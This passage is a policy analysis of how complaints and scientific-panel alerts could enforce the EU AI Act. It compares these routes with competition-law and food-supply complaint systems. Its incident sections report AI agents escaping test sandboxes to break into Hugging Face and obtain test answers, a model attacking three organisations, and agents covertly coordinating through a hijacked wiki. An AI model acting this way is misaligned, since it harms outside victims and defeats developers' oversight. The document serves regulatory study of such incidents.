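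The company's best first step is probably to tell the laboratory. A responsible laboratory will want to fix the problem, and can do so faster than the AI Office can order it to. If the laboratory ignores a well-documented warning, the company's legal position improves, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Code requires signatories to keep monitoring whether those risks remain acceptable after release. Even if the risk did not involve a breach at first, it may by then, and the company can complain about that breach.

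### How long each route takes

Suppose that on day 0, agents built on the laboratory's model destroy control equipment at water companies in three member states. The damage is irreversible, and the laboratory learns that day that its model was involved. The incident remains unresolved until day 70.

For the alert, assume that members need two weeks to test the model through public access and write their case, and one week to vote. The AI Office takes its full two weeks and gives the laboratory three weeks to answer an information request.

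| Day | Provider's reports under the Code | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The laboratory learns of its model's involvement | |
| 1 | | Members read press reports and start work |
| 2 | Initial report due | |
| 15 | | Draft ready |
| 22 | | Vote closes and the panel sends the alert |
| 30 | First update due | |
| 36 | | AI Office informs the Board and sends an information request |
| 57 | | Laboratory's answer due |
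| 58 | Second update due | |
| 130 | Final report due | |

If the laboratory reports on time, the AI Office receives its report 20 days before the panel's alert. The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the laboratory's response, but the laboratory can leave the root cause analysis until the final report on day 130 if it is not ready sooner. The alert could therefore still produce something new, because an information request on day 36 could cover whatever analysis exists by then.

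If the laboratory does not report at all, the alert leads it to give its own account on day 57. That is slow for an emergency, and the AI Office would probably have contacted the laboratory already after seeing the same news coverage as the panel. The delay matters less with a hidden capability, as in the Porto case, because no incident report is coming.

These periods could be much shorter or longer. The regulation sets no minimum time for drafting or voting, and the AI Office can decide on the day it receives an alert. But the AI Office can also postpone its deadline by asking the panel for more information, and the laboratory can ask for more time to answer an information request. Waiting for a regular meeting could add months. According to the European Commission, the panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, almost six months after its appointment. The panel can meet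 sooner when necessary, as it did on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

A downstream provider that told the laboratory about the damage on day 0 could complain much earlier, on day 3, the day after the initial report was due. However, the AI Office would have no deadline for acting on the complaint.

### With and without the provider's help

A complaint or alert *supplements* self-reporting when it adds facts to what the provider has sent, helps the AI Office check it, or prompts an overdue report. It *bypasses* self-reporting when the AI Office can act without the provider's help. The Ghent company's email about the late report supplements self-reporting because it is useful only alongside the laboratory's own report. Both routes can bypass the provider at the start, since neither a complainant nor the panel needs the provider's permission to raise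 a problem. After that, the AI Office usually needs the provider's help.

Whether a complaint needs evidence from inside the laboratory depends on the alleged breach. If the documentation is out of date, the complainant has the provider's document and can test the model against it. If the complainant alleges that the laboratory did not test its model properly, the evidence is inside the laboratory, and the AI Office has to request it. A fine usually requires internal documents as well, to show intent or negligence. In an emergency, though, the complainant's evidence might be enough for the prima facie finding that interim measures require.

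An alert can rest entirely on public evidence, but the evaluation that follows normally requires the provider to grant access. Article 92, as published by the European Commission, says that the Commission "may" request access, which suggests that it can also evaluate a model using access that anyone can buy. That access would probably be enough to confirm the Porto attack, but it would not show what the laboratory knew, how the model behaves without its safety filters, or whether a stronger version exists.

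The AI Office could do the most without the developer's help in the Singapore case. It could download the weights, run the model on its own computers and estimate the training computation from published figures. The Commission could then designate the model even if the developer never answered. Designation would require the developer to assess and mitigate the model's risks, among other duties, and the AI Office would need the developer's help to find out how it does this.

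## What has happened since the rules began to apply in 2025

When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems, the AI Office could not yet compel anyone to answer its questions. The scientific panel was seven weeks old, and the complaint channel had not opened. That incident and others that became public over the following weeks resemble the hypothetical cases above closely enough to serve as a first test of both routes.

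### The year before enforcement

Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's enforcement powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts in the meantime. The Commission considered that the AI Office could act on alerts from August 2025 to assess systemic risks and models' capabilities, although the Office had few formal powers. Bertuzzi called this arrangement key to encouraging companies to adopt the Code of Practice before they faced any fines.

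The legal basis for the plan was incomplete because Article 90 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which did not apply until August 2026. But the rules on classifying models, which let the Commission designate a model after an alert, applied from August 2025. So did Article 68, which makes alerting the AI Office one of the panel's tasks.

The bigger problem was the lack of a panel. The European Commission opened the call for members on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), and applications closed on 14 September, but it did not announce the appointments until 1 June 2026. For the first 303 of the 365 days before enforcement began, nobody could send an alert, however dangerous a model looked.

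The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July 2026 that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, replied that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the enforcement powers took effect.

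An alert about Mythos would have obliged the AI Office to decide whether to act, though it would not have forced Anthropic to grant access any sooner. It would also have let the panel practise drafting and voting on an alert before it faced an emergency.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers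 to the test, apparently without being told to.

In a similar case, Anthropic said its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Another incident at OpenAI began in the spring but became public only around the start of September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company called it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had behaved in ways OpenAI did not intend. Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks before saying anything in public.

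### What the companies told the AI Office

According to Hannes Bastians and panel member Herbosch, OpenAI informed both the AI Office and the public about the Hugging Face incident. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Benifei is a legislator, so his complaint does not establish that the AI Office learned of it that way.

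As a signatory of the Code of Practice, OpenAI had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline was 21 July, the day OpenAI published its own account, if it first learned of its models' involvement from Hugging Face's notice on 16 July, and earlier if its staff had already noticed the escape. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed two questions as still open: how OpenAI detected the breach and how long that took.

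OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web points out that whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay" depends on that date. Regnier also said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations. The AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin relays. It is unclear whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report.

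Whether the companies had to report depends partly on what counts as a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act. The Act's definition leaves some doubt about this, because it requires a result such as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Arnold and Llerena say the incident caused limited financial harm and no physical harm. The Code's separate category for cybersecurity breaches fits the facts much better, but the Code is voluntary.

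The wiki incident is harder to classify. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so The Next Web sees no obvious deadline in the Code that applies. OpenAI may therefore have reported more than the law required. The disclosure framework that the company had promised within weeks could clarify whether it will report cases with no proven harm in future.

American law would not clearly have required a report on the Hugging Face incident either. Arnold and Llerena examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define reportable incidents identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions until they have the information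 a report would give them. The same objection applies to the EU's definition, because a company that sees its agents behave strangely may not know for weeks whether anyone suffered serious harm.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The companies' more basic defence is that the Act does not apply to models they are still testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made this dispute public on 14 October.

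Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, he called the suggestion that an escaping agent has been put into service "a bit of a stretch" and said that the law's drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

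A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that by December there was another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under this argument, the breach happened inside the company before the agents escaped, so it does not depend on where they went.

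The text of the Act gives little support to the comparison with a virus. The exemption depends on whether the provider has released the model, and an accidental escape is not a release. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as a trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to collect reliable data, and an escape is not such a trial. For a model that its provider has never released, Scannell's argument is stronger.

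OpenAI's case is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, according to harmoniousdiscourse in the personal newsletter *The Courtesy Regime*. The exemption covers testing before release. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, it had to assess and mitigate the model's risks, which would seem to include a break-in during a later test. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, and it could also argue that Sol without its filters is not the product it sells. These points might reduce OpenAI's responsibility for what Sol did, but they don't make Sol an unreleased model.

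The duty to notify the Commission can begin during training. It slightly supports the argument about risk assessment, but it is much narrower than a duty to test safely.

The dispute affects alerts as well as fines, because the panel can report only models that the Act covers.

| Reading of the Act | Alert about the unreleased model | Alert about GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| It does not apply to testing before release (Scannell) | No | Yes, if Sol was on the EU market and poses a risk as sold |
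| It applies once a model escapes and affects the EU (the Commission official) | Only after an escape | Yes, with the escape as evidence |
| It requires providers to assess risks in internal research (Bloomberg's sources) | Possibly before an escape | Yes |

On Scannell's reading, panel members could still use the Hugging Face incident as evidence about Sol, but they would have to show that Sol can do something similar with its filters on, or that users can easily get around the filters. They could test this through ordinary public access.

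The Commission official's reading would let the panel report the unreleased model, but only once it had caused trouble in the EU. Under this reading, if panel members learned from a departing employee that a laboratory was testing a dangerous model in a badly secured environment, they would have to wait until the model escaped, even though the purpose of an alert is to prevent that. Only the argument about risk assessment might allow an earlier alert, and a court would find that argument the most novel.

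Herbosch's article gives one panel member's view, and there is no sign that the panel has taken a position. If the panel voted on an alert about OpenAI, the company might object that Herbosch had already made up his mind. The objection would be weak, because an opinion about what the law requires is different from a financial interest, and Herbosch has only one of the 60 votes.

### Whether Hugging Face could have complained

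Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, could complain under Article 89(2) only if it provided an AI system of its own, such as a chat assistant built on any company's model. Being a victim does not give it standing, and neither does hosting other people's models, which is what it is best known for.

Assuming that Hugging Face qualifies, it could not have complained straight away. According to harmoniousdiscourse, it did not know which model was behind the intrusion when it published its notice on 16 July, so it could not name a provider until OpenAI came forward. The Commission opened the complaint channel ten days after that.

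In August, Hugging Face could have alleged that OpenAI infringed Article 55 by failing to assess and mitigate the risk. Hugging Face's records would show when the agents arrived and what they did, but not how well OpenAI had secured the test or whether OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. The records would be more useful for checking the dates in OpenAI's account of what happened than for supporting the allegation.

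If Hugging Face does not qualify, it could send the same records in an ordinary letter or offer to speak at a panel hearing. Another option is to go to court. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in, under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The researchers who found the agents on the German wiki probably had no standing to complain either, unless they provided an AI system. The scientific panel was the more promising route. Its members could have based an alert on the published findings, but they would have had to explain how posts on an abandoned website posed a concrete risk to the Union. They might have argued that the danger was how long the agents had coordinated without anyone at OpenAI stopping them. Agents that can do this on a wiki could presumably do it elsewhere, during a task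 with higher stakes.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the Office's approach before August had been very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler found misleading. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

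A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name them. Virkkunen explained that some providers were left out because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*). Whether a company received a request in August therefore does not indicate whether the Commission suspected it or approved of it.

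The requests came after the summer's incidents, but they went to so many companies that they look like general supervision. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

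*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the Commission from within the EU by October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission defended the law itself. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's argument that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks or face large fines and even bans. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. That claim is hard to reconcile with the dispute over testing, which concerned the same incidents that had prompted the question.

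### The panel's part in the response

On the same day, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. According to the European Commission, the meeting was about the loss-of-control incidents, how far developers can still monitor their models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen told the members what the August requests had covered and that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

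According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts warned that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended. They were also concerned that many incidents might go unreported. These warnings were about the industry rather than one identified model, so they could not have served as an alert without further work.

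dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the new questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

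The European Commission says the panel has contributed to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic since the special meeting. It describes almost the same list of questions as Rapporteur, so the panel's questions were probably in the later round. One question asked for "all instances in which models breached containment". If incidents were going unreported, this was a good question, because a company can discuss the incidents it has disclosed without mentioning others, but it would risk a fine for a misleading answer if it left any out of a complete list.

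The panel achieved this without an alert, so no member had to draft a case against a named model or find 31 votes. The companies still had to answer questions from people who understand the technology. But the AI Office decided whether to ask those questions, and it had good reason to welcome the panel's help because it was already investigating. An alert is most useful when the AI Office has no plans to investigate, and the events of the autumn did not show how an alert would work in that situation.

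The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and its priorities, and invited them to suggest topics for future work. Almost four months after enforcement began, members were still discussing the scope of the panel's initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, had met the AI Board and the Act's advisory forum the week before to discuss how the bodies could work together.

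### Formal investigations in preparation

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc reports that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The break-in at Hugging Face took place in July, when the duties in Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. If the Commission opens proceedings, OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for conduct before 2 August, when the power to fine began. The Commission might reply that some failures continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI did not correct or a report that it still had not filed. OpenAI could not use this argument for an incorrect answer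 to one of the autumn's requests, because it would have given the answer after 2 August.

### No alert or complaint made public

The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its accounts of the panel's work up to late November. In its public statements about OpenAI and Anthropic, it refers to incident reports, voluntary documents and information requests, but not to a complaint from a downstream provider.

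Both routes may still have been used, since the Commission handles complaints confidentially and probably does not have to publish alerts. The Commission also need not say what prompted an information request. Some of the 30 or more companies that the AI Office contacted in August may have been the subject of a complaint in the first three weeks after the complaint channel opened, without knowing it.

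The lack of public reports is somewhat better evidence that there have been no alerts than that there have been no complaints. The panel was still settling the scope of its first projects in late November, so it had probably not yet organised a vote of 60 people on a particular model. A complaint requires only one software company and a completed template. The Commission could settle the question for both by publishing the number it has received each year, without identifying anyone.

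### Staff and the providers' own word

The AI Office has few people to follow up the complaints and alerts it receives. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Next Web gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The two figures may come from different dates or count different posts.

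If one specialist needed four weeks to read each reply to the August requests and check it against other evidence, thirty replies would take 120 weeks of work. That would occupy the whole 36-person unit for more than three weeks, without counting work on the incidents, follow-up questions or any model evaluations. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not seem to match the scale and complexity of its tasks.

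In November, the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a related criticism in an open letter to the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they argue that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in evaluations. They also call on the Commission to follow up its information requests with stronger measures where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

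The letter was addressed to the EU's heads of state and government, not the Commission. The Commission's position on the underlying complaint has to be inferred from what it said and did that autumn. Virkkunen maintained that the rules were adequate and promised "all necessary steps" to make companies follow them. The AI Office asked providers about external evaluation and, according to Mätzler, appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing. These steps go some way towards verification, but a provider responds to a request for information with another declaration, although it can be fined if that declaration is false.

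The incidents support the letter's criticism. The victim of the Hugging Face break-in was the first to report it publicly, outside researchers found the agents on the wiki, and Anthropic disclosed its own models' attacks. Since August, the AI Office has had the legal power to demand access to a model and check a provider's claims itself. As of early December, the Commission had not announced using this power with either company.

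## What complaints and expert warnings have achieved in other fields

Complaints and alerts under the AI Act have no public results yet, but similar procedures in other fields do. Companies have reported one another to the Commission for breaches of competition law since the 1960s. Food suppliers in the UK and the EU can complain about the supermarkets that buy from them. Since 2016, a board consisting mostly of central bankers has warned European governments about risks in their housing markets.

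### Complaints in EU competition law

EU competition law bans cartels, other agreements that restrict competition, and the abuse of a dominant market position. Regulation 773/2004 governs how the European Commission handles complaints about breaches. A complainant must show a "legitimate interest", which usually means that the conduct harms it or, if it is an association, its members. Customers, competitors and consumer groups can all qualify. The AI Act allows only downstream providers to complain, which is a narrower group, but does not require them to show harm.

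The competition procedure also has steps that the AI Act lacks. The Commission tries to tell complainants within four months what it proposes to do, according to the EUR-Lex summary of its 2004 notice on complaints. If the Commission intends to reject a complaint, Regulation 773/2004 requires it to give its reasons and let the complainant reply. If the reply does not change the Commission's view, it must issue a rejection decision, which the complainant can challenge in court.

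This does not mean that the Commission has to investigate. In 1988, an Italian car dealer called Automec complained that BMW had ended its dealership, and asked the Commission to order BMW to supply it again. The Commission refused to pursue the matter, partly because an Italian court was already dealing with the dispute. In the Court of First Instance's *Automec Srl v Commission of the European Communities* (1992), the judges upheld the refusal. They held that the Commission must examine carefully the facts and legal arguments a complainant puts forward, but may then decide that other cases matter more. In making that choice, it should weigh three things:

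- how important the alleged infringement is for the common market;
- how likely the Commission is to prove it;
- how much investigation that would take.

The AI Act does not require the AI Office to apply this test, but an office with few staff will probably reason similarly. The Ghent company's complaint that the laboratory's documentation was out of date would do well on the second and third points, since the company can supply the proof itself and one request for information might settle the matter. A complaint that the laboratory tests its models badly would be more important but would take much more work to investigate.

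The court also held that the Commission could not have ordered BMW to contract with Automec, so even a successful complaint would not have restored the dealership.

Later judgments made clear what a complainant can and cannot demand:

- A letter from Commission staff rejecting a complaint can be enough to go to court over, and judges can review a decision to close the file, the Court of First Instance (1994) ruled. The complainants were two consumer organisations that objected to a limit on imports of Japanese cars into the UK, and they won.
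- A complainant has no right to a decision on whether an infringement took place. Under the Court of First Instance's *IECC v Commission* (1998), the Commission may reject a complaint for lack of EU interest before it has investigated anything, or after.
- The Commission must still assess each complaint individually. The European Court of Justice (1999) did not let it drop a case merely because the disputed practice had stopped, without checking whether the effects continued.

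The 1999 rule would help downstream providers if it applied to them. A model provider can correct its documentation or withdraw a faulty version within days of hearing about a complaint, and the AI Office might then be tempted to close the case. But other companies may still have products in use that they designed around the old documentation.

It is uncertain whether any of this case law carries over to the AI Act. Competition complainants can go to court because the regulation entitles them to a decision, whereas Article 89(2) gives only a right to complain. The Court of Justice has been strict with complainants who lack such an entitlement. In 2005, it held that the mobile phone company T-Mobile Austria could not challenge the Commission's refusal to act on its complaint that Austria had favoured a rival operator. That complaint relied on a Treaty article that does not mention complaints,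 so a downstream provider would have a somewhat better case. The provider could reasonably argue that a right to complain is worthless unless somebody reads the complaint carefully, but would find it harder to argue that the Commission owes it a formal decision.

In December 1998, the American computer company Sun Microsystems complained to the Commission that Microsoft would not give it the technical information its server software needed to work properly with Windows. The complaint led to a decision in March 2004, in which the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position, fined it €497 million and ordered it to disclose the information. Sun's position resembled that of a downstream provider with poor documentation, because its products had to work with something that another company controlled and would not fully explain.

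The case took more than five years, though, and a language model would be long obsolete by then. An AI Act case ought to be quicker, because the Commission mainly has to compare a document with a model to prove a breach of Article 53(1)(b). To prove an abuse of dominance, it has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and assess the effects on competition. Sun was also a large company with its own lawyers and a direct commercial interest in the outcome. Many firms that build on language models will not be in that position.

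### The complaint about LinkedIn's advertising

A complaint under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, produced a result much faster. The law forbids platforms to target advertising using sensitive data, such as people's political views, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Bits of Freedom's *LinkedIn restricts ad targeting after our complaint* (2024) describes how this Dutch digital rights organisation and three others found that advertisers could get around the ban on the professional network LinkedIn. Advertisers could aim ads at members of particular LinkedIn groups, whose names might reveal the members' religion or political party. The four organisations complained to the Commission in February 2024.

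A month later, the Commission sent LinkedIn a request for information. On 7 June, the European Commission (2024) announced that LinkedIn had switched the function off throughout the EU, and said that its request had followed the organisations' complaint. The change came a little over three months after the complaint. *LinkedIn to limit targeted ads in EU after complaint* (Sawers, 2024) says LinkedIn insisted that it had complied with the law all along. The Commission had not found an infringement or imposed a fine before the change, so the request for information seems to have been enough.

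The organisations had no special standing, because the Digital Services Act lets users and the bodies that represent them complain to national authorities but gives them no right to complain to the Commission. In effect, they sent the Commission a well-researched letter. This is encouraging for the researchers, hospitals and patients whom the AI Act's complaint channel excludes, because they can also write to the Commission.

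Several features of the case made it easy, however. Anyone could open LinkedIn's advertising tool and see the problem, so the Commission did not have to rely on the complainants' word. The ban was specific, and LinkedIn could comply by removing one advertising option, without redesigning anything. Most of these features would also be present in a complaint about outdated documentation, but none would be in a complaint that a laboratory has underestimated the risk of its model helping with cyberattacks.

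Timing may also have helped. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA* lists the request to LinkedIn alongside requests to Meta and a group of eight platforms, so the Commission was already actively using this power. The AI Office has been in a similar position since August 2026, with more than 30 companies under questioning.

The complainants also made their case in public. *Privacy win*, by EDRi, the European network that was one of the four, credits pressure from both civil society and the Commission's enforcement staff. Campaigning organisations can apply that pressure because they do not depend on anything they buy from LinkedIn. The Ghent company could hardly run a press campaign against the laboratory whose model its only product uses.

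One success is also weak evidence of how such complaints usually turn out. The Commission announces the cases in which a platform concedes, but complaints that achieve nothing leave much less of a record.

### Whether companies complain about those they depend on

The best evidence on complaints by dependent companies comes from the grocery trade. In the UK, an official called the Groceries Code Adjudicator enforces a code of practice that requires the 14 largest grocery retailers to treat their direct suppliers fairly, for example by paying on time. The Adjudicator can fine a retailer up to 1% of its UK turnover. It has also surveyed suppliers every year since 2014.

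The UK's Groceries Code Adjudicator gives complainants much stronger protection than anything in the AI Act. By law, the Adjudicator must keep suppliers' identities secret if they wish. Suppliers can also report problems through an anonymous website. When the Adjudicator raises an issue with a retailer, he leaves out the supplier's name and even the type of product, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* (2026). He can also combine several suppliers' reports so that none of them stands out. The retailers' compliance officers promised confidentiality too in 2021, and in February 2023 all the retailers covered by the code promised that suppliers would face no negative consequences for raising issues.

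The table combines the Department's figures up to 2025 with those in the Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026).

| Share of UK suppliers | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had at least one problem under the code | 79% | 35% | 36% | 33% | 30% | 32% |
| Would report a problem to the Adjudicator | 38% | 55% | 58% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

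The share of suppliers willing to report has risen by 22 percentage points since 2014, when it was 38%. The legal duty of secrecy already existed then, so it does not explain the increase. Afterwards, suppliers got to know the Adjudicator, retailers behaved better, and the promises of 2021 and 2023 followed. Most of the increase came before 2023. In the three years after the retailers promised not to retaliate, willingness rose by only two points.

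The 2026 survey had 2,689 responses, 2,466 of them from direct suppliers. Of the 40% who would not report a problem or were unsure, 38% feared that the retailer would find out and that their business would suffer. That is about 15% of all suppliers:

0.40 × 0.38 ≈ 0.15.

The same calculation for 2023, when 42% were reluctant and 41% of those gave this reason, comes to about 17%. Fear has therefore declined a little, but a substantial minority still does not trust a legal guarantee of secrecy that is more than a decade old. Fear also explains only part of the reluctance. If everyone who cites it became willing to report, a quarter of suppliers would still hold back, some because they doubt that the Adjudicator could do anything and others because they would rather deal with the problem themselves.

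Most of the reluctant suppliers have not ruled out reporting. In the 2025 survey, 36% were unsure and only 6% were unwilling, according to Food Manufacture's *Suppliers still hesitant to report retail issues, despite ‘no retaliation’ promise* (2025). But when the polling company YouGov interviewed 28 of the surveyed suppliers at length, ten said they would not take a problem under the code to the Adjudicator. Their comments suggested that the promises of no retaliation were not working in practice.

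They may have had good reason to think so. In 2025, 28% of direct suppliers (presumably of those who had raised an issue) reported that a relationship had suffered as a result, compared with 30% in 2023. A relationship can suffer without anyone intending revenge, for instance because a buyer becomes more formal with a supplier who quotes the rules, but that distinction may not matter much to a small company deciding whether to complain.

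Suppliers also act differently from how they say they would. The Groceries Code Adjudicator's *GCA Annual Survey 2026* (2026) found that only 8% of direct suppliers had raised an issue with a retailer in the past year, although 32% had experienced one. If only suppliers who had experienced an issue raised one, about a quarter of them did so. The share raising an issue was highest among Amazon's suppliers, at 11%, and Amazon also had by far the worst score for following the code. So suppliers do complain more where they are treated worse, but most of them still don't complain.

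The Adjudicator has used the reports he gets mainly to put quiet pressure on retailers. He first tells the retailer's compliance officer about a problem, then asks for an investigation and a reply, and takes formal action only if the practice continues. Supporters point to his quick intervention when Tesco introduced a fee on suppliers' online sales, after which Tesco confirmed that the fee was voluntary. He and his predecessor have opened only three formal investigations since 2013, into Tesco, the Co-op and Amazon. Some suppliers and charities think this is too few, and suppliers told YouGov that they wanted to see more of what happens to the problems they report. The AI Office's preference for dialogue could frustrate complainants in the same way, particularly since the Office need not tell them how the dialogue is going.

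A similar EU law, Directive 2019/633, prohibits a list of unfair trading practices in the food supply chain, such as late payment and cancelling orders for perishable goods at short notice, and requires every member state to have an authority that enforces the ban. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Directive (EU) 2019/633 on unfair trading practices* (2025) reports that these authorities received 693 complaints from 2021 to 2024, from a food chain with about 10 million farms and businesses. Over the same period, they opened 3,984 cases on their own initiative, nearly six for every complaint. They closed 2,462 investigations and found an infringement in 754 of them, or 31%. The figures do not show how many of those 754 investigations began with a complaint.

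The small number of complaints may understate how often suppliers were treated unfairly. In a 2024 survey by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, more than a quarter of suppliers reported late payment for non-perishable products, and a similar share reported that buyers had changed contracts unilaterally. When asked why they had not reported such practices to the authorities, 29% of respondents cited fear of retaliation, about a fifth thought the practice was customary and not worth reporting, and 19% did not trust the authority to help. Only about half knew which authority to contact. The exact percentages are uncertain because the survey had just 434 respondents, who chose to take part, and suppliers with a grievance are more likely than others to answer a questionnaire about unfair treatment.

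This directive also requires authorities to protect a complainant's identity on request, but the protection has limits. An accused buyer has a right to defend itself, and to do so it generally has to learn something about the complaint. The European Commission reports that suppliers in Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden doubted they would remain anonymous. A buyer with only a few suppliers may be able to work out who complained from the facts alone. Similarly, if the Ghent company complained about how a model handles patient files of more than 100 pages, the laboratory could narrow the source down to very few customers, even if the Commission removed the company's name.

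Member states have tried several ways around this problem, with mixed results:

- France, Ireland and Lithuania accept anonymous tips, which can prompt an authority to open a case of its own. Across the surveys behind the evaluation, most respondents rated tips as only moderately or minimally effective.
- Austria has a Fairness Office that examines complaints confidentially and passes them to the competition authority only if the supplier agrees. Respondents who knew such arrangements generally judged them positively.
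- Producer organisations may complain on behalf of their members, so that no single farmer has to come forward. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Unfair Trading Practices Directive* (2025), nobody used this option.

The last result is surprising, because most of the British representative groups that answered the UK government's consultation said they would consider raising an issue for a member. Here too, groups may find it easier to be willing in principle than to act. The AI Act does not let an association of software companies complain on its members' behalf, because the association is not a downstream provider unless it supplies an AI system itself.

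The Commission concluded that authorities should rely less on individual complaints and open more cases themselves. The Commission has little reason to expect downstream providers, who have to sign their complaints, to be less afraid to complain than farmers.

There are two reasons they might be, however. A farmer with a lorry full of lettuce has to sell it this week, often to one of very few buyers. The Ghent company, by contrast, is the laboratory's customer and can in principle move to a competing model, although it would have to adapt and test its program again. The laboratory also earns money from the company and would normally prefer to keep it. But losing a single small customer would not hurt the laboratory much, and it could still retaliate by being slow with technical support, withholding early access to new models or declining to renew a discount.

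The second reason is that a software company can often document its case without help. It can save and reproduce a model's answers, whereas a supplier threatened over the telephone has no evidence of the threat.

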